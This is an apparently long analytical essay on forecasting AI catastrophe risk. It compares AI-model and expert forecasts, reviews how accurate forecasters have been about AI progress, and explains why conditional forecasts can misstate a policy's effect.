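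Each week, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows the four forecasts separately and their median (the midpoint of the middle two).

The table compares the medians from 10 September with the LEAP experts' medians from three months earlier. The questions were worded similarly but not identically.

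| Outcome | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | Experts | Not listed | 4.2% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' median is three times the experts', and almost all of the difference comes from their AI forecasts. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5 points for other causes in the models' forecasts and 2.2 in the experts'.

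The 6% median depends heavily on which models take part. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The two models in between must average 6%, and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at 4.5% or higher. Three of the four models therefore gave at least twice the experts' figure, and one gave less than the experts did. If a new model that also forecast 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if nothing in the world had changed. The institute will have to replace models often as better ones come out, so a sudden change in the median could be due only to a change in which models take part.

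The dashboard also has conditional forecasts, mostly about capabilities. Each model predicts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming faster or slower progress than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase is far smaller than the one between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, but it assumes only six months of somewhat faster progress, while LEAP's rapid scenario assumes AI that can match the best humans at almost everything.

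According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the white paper that accompanies the dashboard also contains preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. The institute's launch announcement doesn't include their results, so it gives no effect size for any policy. The value of these forecasts depends on where the models' probabilities come from and how well the models handle conditional questions.

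### Where the models' probabilities may come from

A language model's training text includes many published estimates of AI risk, so the model may just repeat them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The question came from the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and had no end date. The models couldn't search the web.

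The models' median answer was 10%, and nine out of ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed much more. Their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Such close agreement between models from so many companies is suspicious, because experts disagree widely on this question and independent estimates would probably vary more. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were repeating a familiar number. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

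More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have learned more from writing by people who worry about it. AIRO uses only the most capable models, so either effect could make its forecasts higher than those from a broader selection.

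AIRO's models search the web for current evidence before they forecast, and they evidently did not just copy the LEAP experts, or their forecast for 2050 would have been 2%. However, their searches can also turn up older estimates. Their 12.3% for 2100 is very close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. This may be a coincidence, but the models may also have drawn on the experts' estimate, in which case the two numbers are not independent evidence.

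Small weekly changes are also hard to interpret because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Kauk asked each model the same question five times, only about half of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their settings. The rest came from differences between repeated runs. Averaging the five answers made the results much more reliable.

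### How well AI models forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI models forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The finding is based on the institute's own benchmark, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on real events.

Good Judgment, the company that awards the superforecaster title, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The AI systems have kept improving since then, and the institute has to estimate statistically how the humans would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection has merit, and a live team of superforecasters might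 well beat the 2024 scores.

A Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

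Another criticism of ForecastBench is that some of its questions give forecasters the current prediction market price, which is itself a good forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026. Among those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying the price, and none did clearly better. The superforecasters' median was one of the two forecasters that came closest to beating the price, which is hard to do because it already reflects many people's judgement. But a model that does well by starting from the market price has no similarly good forecast to start from for an AI catastrophe in 2050, where published forecasts range from almost zero to near certainty.

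Superforecasters on the LEAP panel had similar doubts when the institute asked them about AI forecasting in the fifth wave. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), they gave reasons why the benchmark might overstate AI's skill, and expected AI to be weaker where data are scarce. There are almost no data on AI catastrophes, but this makes forecasting them harder for humans too, so it is a reason to trust both less rather than to prefer the humans.

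### Conditional and causal questions

The evidence is worse for conditional questions, the kind that matters most to policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions.

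Models have improved a great deal since then, and their conditional forecasts have probably improved too. The people Alexander spoke to expected gradual progress. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a new test and expects results within a few months. Until then, an AI model's policy-conditional forecasts deserve less trust than its forecasts of, say, elections.

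AI models have one practical advantage over human panels, which is that they can answer far more questions. This helps when an alarming accident prompts a law, because a forecast conditional on the law mixes the law's effect with the danger that the accident revealed. A forecaster can reduce this problem by answering separately for each combination of circumstances, such as with and without an accident. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI model. At least one company already tries something like this, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

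The institute has found a way to test it using *Freeciv*, a free computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play both versions forward many times. This shows them how much the change altered the result, which nobody can know for a real law, and they can compare that with the AI model's prediction. Good results would not prove that a model can forecast the effect of an AI treaty, because a game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than politics, but bad results would be a strong warning against relying on it.

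*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes basing regulation on such forecasts. A government agency or outside body would give AI forecasting models read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster within one to twelve months if a developer released its new system, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Superforecasters would serve as a backstop until the models had proved equally good.

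The short time spans are an improvement on forecasts for 2100, and access to internal research would give the models evidence that LEAP's experts mostly lack. But, as with the epidemic forecasts for 2028, it could take many years to find out whether the estimates were accurate. The agency would also need to know the risk if the developer held the system back, because stopping one company might reduce the risk very little if rivals were about to release something equally dangerous.

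## How accurate these forecasters have been about AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But the people who made those forecasts also predicted how quickly AI would improve, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If one group has been much more accurate about AI so far, its forecasts of risk might deserve more weight.

### The settled questions from 2022

The clearest results from the 2022 tournament concern four tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best school pupils). The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

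| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three, which is fairly weak evidence. Multiplying the four ratios together would give a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

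Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts were more accurate on AI, but their less accurate forecasts on clean energy offset that advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

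The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The results may reflect how much change each group tends to expect more than how well it understands AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gives some support for using group medians, as most of the studies do. But even the median did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

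### Forecasts since 2025

AI has already reached or nearly reached several levels that members of the institute's LEAP panel expected much later.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by the end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
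| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On the programming test, AI seemed to make five years of expected progress in a few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. The forecast was still far too low, but by less than the jump from one to five suggests.

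For the question about software tasks, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that record before the survey closed. The median expert's forecast for the end of the year was then only about 20 minutes above the record, with more than seven months to go.

Todd, a panellist, thinks many forecasters made two mistakes, because he made them too. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores grow. A score that doubles every few months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, while a forecaster who adds two points each time predicts only 10%. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard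 mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists forecast a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

Scoring forecasts this early is biased towards finding underestimates. If someone forecasts that AI will reach 33% by 2030, we can learn that the forecast was too low as soon as AI passes 33%, but we can't learn that it was too high until 2030. Todd scored many forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, so his list was bound to lean more towards underestimates than one compiled in January 2027 would. The Olympiad question probably has the same problem, since a question about the year of AI's first gold can't be settled until AI wins one. But the bias can't explain all the underestimates, because forecasters were also too low on questions with fixed dates that have passed.

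### Forecasters who were close or too fast

The 421 people whose forecasts are analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did much better on benchmarks. They were mostly recruited online, and were asked to predict AI's results for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%) and for a set of machine-learning tasks, but 20 points too low on a hacking test and seven points too high on a programming test.

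The survey is weak evidence that people who worry about AI understand it better, because it had no comparison group of sceptics and asked about one year ahead, when a forecaster can mostly extend a recent trend. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even this group badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. It expected the three companies in the survey to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

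*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a year, predicted progress that was too fast on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace it described, which they later raised to about 75%. Todd likewise found that the heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. So the record since 2025 supports forecasts faster than the panel's medians, but it isn't a reason to trust the fastest ones.

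### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters gave almost exactly the same probability for 2030.

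The answer came a week short of a year after the survey closed, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI had set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said that "we didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

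The panel's question is still open, however, because it resolves only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. The institute can't do this until at least two years after publication and general acceptance by mathematicians, and it took seven years for the one problem solved earlier. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave a 2027 resolution only a 2% chance because he had read these rules. He will almost certainly be right, even though AI solved the problem before the deadline.

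A rough calculation suggests that the panel underestimated AI, even if its forecasts allowed for the time the rules require for recognition. A straight line from 20% at the end of 2030 to 60% at the end of 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038. If recognition takes two to seven years, the median expert expected the solution itself between about 2031 and 2036, but it came in 2026.

Other experts were much further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for a comparable achievement was about 2054. These researchers differed from LEAP's experts far more than LEAP's experts differed from its superforecasters, so it is hard to assess the accuracy of "the experts" as a single group.

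In their written reasons, many people with low forecasts argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, or that AI could apply known techniques but not develop new ideas. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Some panellists with low forecasts dismissed such statements from companies. This made their forecasts less accurate, although a different company was the first to solve one. Dismissing such statements is usually sensible, and Hassabis had a commercial interest in sounding confident. Mayland took his statement seriously and gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the median.

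### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Most participants in the 2025 biosecurity study expected AI to match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* doesn't give separate dates for superforecasters and experts on the virology test, so this result doesn't show which group was closer. It does show that people with deep knowledge of virology can predict AI's progress in the field at least five years too late.

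A laboratory trial later that year had the opposite result. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three tasks that people must master to rebuild a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by putting DNA into cells. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

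Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many beginners would complete all three tasks. The table shows the median forecasts and the result. The last column is the difference between two medians, so it only roughly shows how much each group expected AI to help.

| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
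| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 47 experts | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the true success rates, and those of the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest away. Ten of the 15 most accurate forecasters were superforecasters, and the other five were biosecurity experts. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so another trial could easily reverse the order.

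The superforecasters were more accurate because they expected most beginners to fail with or without AI. They were no better than the experts as a whole at predicting how much AI would help, since both groups thought it would about double the success rate. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, but they greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

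The trial was also small for measuring something so rare. Its percentages match five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. A 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, which excludes the panel's 27% and, narrowly, the superforecasters' 16%. But a modest benefit is possible. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, a group of 77 would still have had four or fewer successes about 11% of the time.

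After seeing the results, most panellists lowered their forecasts for future trials. Their median prediction for the AI group is now 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. This may be an overcorrection, because models have improved a great deal since summer 2025 and the new forecasts seem to barely allow for that.

### Too slow on capabilities, too high on one real-world effect

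Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but in the one trial they overestimated how much it would help people. Both errors can happen in the same field, as the two virology results show. A model can answer an expert's question about a failed experiment without being much help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the manual skill to do the work.

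Forecasters underestimated two of AI's real-world effects, its revenue and its use at work. But Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. It seems that people generally start paying for AI quickly, but that AI takes much longer to change laboratory work or the economy.

In forecasts of catastrophe, the two errors could cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 5% chance that a disaster follows if it does. The risk from this ability is then 20% × 5% = 1%. If AI gains the ability in 2026, but a trial convinces the forecaster that the chance of a disaster following is only 1%, the risk is still 100% × 1% = 1%, because the two fivefold errors offset each other.

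The settled questions also differ from a question about catastrophe in a more basic way, because researchers can compare a forecast of a test score with the actual score. Another year without a catastrophe will barely distinguish a good forecast from a bad one, as with the epidemic forecasts for 2028. One formula that individual forecasters failed to beat was to predict no change, and on extinction that formula would score perfectly every year until an extinction happened.

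Nearly all of the settled questions asked what would happen, not what difference an action would make. The exception is the laboratory trial, in which Active Site observed beginners both with and without AI, so the forecasters' predictions for both conditions could be checked. They expected a sizeable effect, but Active Site detected none. If people generally overestimate the effects of interventions, the effect sizes in the policy studies may also be too large. But this was a single trial, and it tested the effect of giving people a tool, not the effect of a policy. A licensing law can't be tested in the same way, because no government can randomly apply it to half of its country's AI developers.

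### Which group deserves more weight?

The argument for weighting forecasts by past accuracy is that a forecaster who thought in 2022 that AI had almost no chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 was missing something about how the technology was developing. Superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than experts did, which left less time for a catastrophe before 2100. On this view, their risk forecasts were low partly because of a mistake that is now visible, and readers should move some way towards the experts' forecasts.

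However, correcting that mistake would probably not change their forecasts of AI risk much. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and none of the settled questions cover that. In the tournament, participants with good short-run scores were no more or less worried than the rest, so the scores don't help resolve the disagreement. In the laboratory study, the most accurate forecasters gave a slightly lower risk of an epidemic, but the difference was tiny compared with the disagreement among them.

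Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI mostly earned them by extending graphs of technical progress, a method that doesn't work for politics. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its predictions of a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps mostly failed. *AI 2027* has a similar record. It predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

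To estimate how much a compute limit would reduce the risk from AI, a forecaster has to judge whether governments would enforce it, whether companies would move abroad and how China would respond. Superforecasters may be better than experts at judging these things, because they earned their title largely on questions about governments. But they may be worse at judging how dangerous the AI would be without the limit. If so, a single weight for each group's forecasts can't reflect its accuracy on both kinds of question.

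The choice of weights also matters less than one might expect. The table shows different averages of the two groups' 2022 median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% and 12%). A geometric mean multiplies the forecasts instead of adding them, so it gives a lower result than an ordinary average when they are far apart.

| Weight | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters count double | 5.4% | 3.8% |
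| Equal | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Experts count double | 8.7% | 6.7% |

Doubling either group's weight changes the equal-weight answer by less than a third, about as much as switching from one kind of average to the other. Getting a very different number requires ignoring one group almost completely, which neither group's record justifies. For the speed of AI progress, it is reasonable to give the 2022 experts somewhat more weight and to include a trend line. For catastrophe, it makes more sense to follow Karger's advice and test a decision against each forecast separately.

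The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts' forecast will look much better if he does, since they thought it nine times as likely, but the superforecasters' will look only slightly better if he doesn't, since they gave that a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%.

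## Why a conditional forecast may not show what a policy does

Even a perfectly accurate forecaster could mislead a legislator who asks only for conditional forecasts. To estimate the risk of catastrophe if a licensing law passes, the forecaster has to consider the circumstances in which it would pass. Those circumstances may be more or less dangerous than others for reasons unrelated to the law's effects.

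Statisticians write P(catastrophe | law) for the probability of a catastrophe once you learn that the law has passed, and P(catastrophe | do(law)) for the probability if someone imposes the law regardless of other circumstances. To work out the policy effect, a legislator needs an estimate of the second probability, which is called a causal forecast.

### A law that halves the risk but seems to raise it

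Suppose that AI is dangerous in 20% of possible worlds. Without a law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% in those worlds and 1% in the rest. Legislators can partly see the danger, so they pass the law in half of the dangerous worlds but only a tenth of the safer ones. The law halves the risk wherever it passes.

| World | Share of all worlds | Risk of catastrophe | Share × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with the law | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
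| Dangerous, without it | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Safer, with the law | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Safer, without it | 72% | 1% | 0.72% |

The law passes in 18% of worlds and fails in 82%, so the conditional forecasts are:

- If the law passes: (0.50% + 0.04%) ÷ 0.18 = 3.0%
- If it does not: (1.00% + 0.72%) ÷ 0.82 = 2.1%

The law seems to raise the risk by almost half. The causal forecasts show the opposite:

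- If someone imposes the law everywhere: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%
- If someone blocks it everywhere: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The conditional forecasts are correct. About 56% of the worlds with the law are dangerous, compared with 12% of those without it, and a good forecaster takes that difference into account. The same could easily be true of AI policy, since participants in the Metaculus workshop thought a disaster would make compute limits more likely.

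The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Now suppose that the law has no effect, and that it passes in a tenth of the dangerous worlds and half of the safer ones, perhaps because competent governments both pass laws and keep AI safe. The forecasts would then be 1.4% with the law and 3.8% without it, so the law would seem to remove more than 60% of the risk. This bias may partly explain why the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the risk with an international pause at less than half the risk without one. Countries that could agree on and enforce a pause could probably deal with many other AI problems too.

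### The argument over decision markets

People have argued for years about this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a decision market, people bet on what will happen if an organisation chooses a particular option, and they get their money back if it chooses something else. The organisation then picks the option with the best forecast. Hanson calls government by this method "futarchy".

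The blogger Anders_H argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) that a conditional forecast may not show what a policy does. In his example, whether Kim Jong Un is still in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Traders would therefore link her election with an attack, even though electing her would do nothing to cause one.

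Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example closer to policy. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better if it replaced Elon Musk as chief executive, but have heard rumours that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumours would look true, and she might damage the company next. Traders could therefore expect a lower share price if she fires him, even though they think firing him would help. In the same way, forecasters might take an emergency limit on AI training as a sign that the government had seen something frightening in a classified briefing.

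The problem remains even when the market makes the decision. Dynomight imagines two coins, A and B. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay a dollar for heads. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, they will pay nearly a dollar for a bet on it. They win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and they get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this market as an experiment, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

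In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing in advance when the decision will be made, so that the price already reflects everything the decision-maker knows. This could work for a company with a scheduled board vote, but it is much less useful for AI policy, because participants in these studies forecast laws that might pass years later, after legislators have learned things that nobody knows yet.

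### Telling forecasters to hold all else equal

The easiest remedy is to change the question. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates to illustrate the problem. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the US government introduced a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

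In August 2020, 22 forecasters with strong records, working in two separate teams, estimated how many deaths each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies would prevent. They expected a federal mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths that year. They expected a mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent more than 40,000, less than the sum of their forecasts for the three policies separately. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

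The researchers measured each policy's effect against an ordinary forecast of deaths, which can understate the effect. In the law example, the ordinary forecast is 2.26%, so imposing the law immediately would seem to lower that figure by 0.86 percentage points instead of 1.4. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking what would happen if the government did not act immediately, which would reduce this problem.

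A larger difficulty for AI is that "everything else unchanged" makes less sense for bigger policies. A mask mandate can start tomorrow, but an enforced international pause needs inspectors and China's cooperation, and it is unclear why China would cooperate if nothing else had changed. Forecasters might also imagine very different levels of compliance, from a treaty that everybody obeys to one that everybody ignores. Nobody can check whether they follow the instruction to hold everything else fixed, and someone who reads that Congress passed a drastic AI law may find it hard not to wonder what danger prompted it.

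### Conditioning on more variables

Forecasters can also answer separately for dangerous and safer worlds. In the example, they would say 5% with the law and 10% without it in dangerous worlds, and 0.5% and 1% in safer ones. The law halves the risk in both cases. Weighting the answers by how common each kind of world is (20% and 80%) gives 1.4% and 2.8%, the correct causal forecasts. Karger and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2022, in which forecasters estimate a policy's effect on every branch of a conditional tree.

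The weights must be the same with and without the law. Using the share of dangerous worlds among those where the law passes, 56%, would give 3.0% again.

In practice nobody can directly observe whether a world is "dangerous", so forecasters would have to use a visible sign such as a major AI accident. Suppose such an accident happens in 60% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safer ones, and legislators respond to the underlying danger, not to the accident. If forecasters answer separately for worlds with and without an accident, and weight the answers correctly, they get 2.6% with the law and 2.2% without it. The false increase shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.3, but the law still looks harmful.

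Alexander argues that a set of conditional forecasts amounts to a causal forecast if it includes enough relevant variables, which AI models could handle more easily than people. This is right if the variables include everything that affects both the law's chances of passing and the risk. But including some variables that the law itself affects would make the answer worse. If a compute limit reduces risk by making a race between companies less intense, then comparing worlds with equally intense races would hide the benefit. More computing power doesn't remove the need to decide which variables are causes of the law and which are its effects.

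### Letting chance decide

Randomised trials solve the problem in medicine. Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Trials that give people vitamin D at random suggest that it reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

A government could also make some decisions by chance. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes that organisations using decision markets randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise adopt, which is less harmful than randomly adopting changes that nobody wanted. A reader replied that forecasts would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the example of the law supports this. If a lottery cancelled the law in 5% of the cases where legislators had passed it, the ordinary "no law" forecast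 would barely change, from 2.10% to 2.14%. But the forecast risk would be 6% if the lottery cancelled the law and 3% if the law survived. These two forecasts cover the same kinds of worlds, so comparing them would show that the law halves the risk.

The drawback is that the lottery sometimes cancels a good law. Here, a 5% chance of cancelling a law that lowers the risk by three percentage points would raise the risk by 0.15 points if legislators passed the law. If a catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, that is at least 1.2 million more deaths in expectation. Legislatures are unlikely to accept this to improve a forecast. Researchers could instead ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect. This wouldn't cancel any laws and may be easier to picture than "all else equal", but nobody can score the answers because the coin toss will never happen.

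### Practising on simulated worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports early tests of causal forecasting in the computer game *Freeciv*. The researchers tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine AI models in the comparison forecast the altered games somewhat better, on average, when they knew about the change. The researchers describe these pilots as a demonstration, not a full test.

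In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 11 models and 475 game worlds. From a saved game, they played out one version with no change, one with a real change and one with a placebo change that should hardly matter. They scored each model on how well it predicted the size of the effect, with 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting no effect.

In the main setting, all 11 models scored below 0, so each would have done better by always predicting no effect. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they often exaggerated its size, and they changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Opus 5 is one of the four models on the AIRO dashboard. If these weaknesses carry over to AI policy, such a model's forecast of whether a law would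 help deserves more trust than its estimate of how much the law would help.

Li and colleagues estimate that, because of random events in the game, even someone with complete knowledge of it would score about 0.39. But randomness doesn't explain the negative scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself, while a version with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities scored 0.13. Nobody could write an equally reliable manual for international AI policy.

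*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time about fines at daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. AI policies may also have surprising effects. The Metaculus participants expected compute limits to increase the number of leading developers, which is not an obvious result.

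### Forecasts that nobody can score

However well a question is worded, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration gave the international pause only a 5% chance, so their forecasts of the risk with a pause will probably never be scored. A forecaster paid only for forecasts that resolve also has little reason to spend a day on one whose condition will probably never be met.

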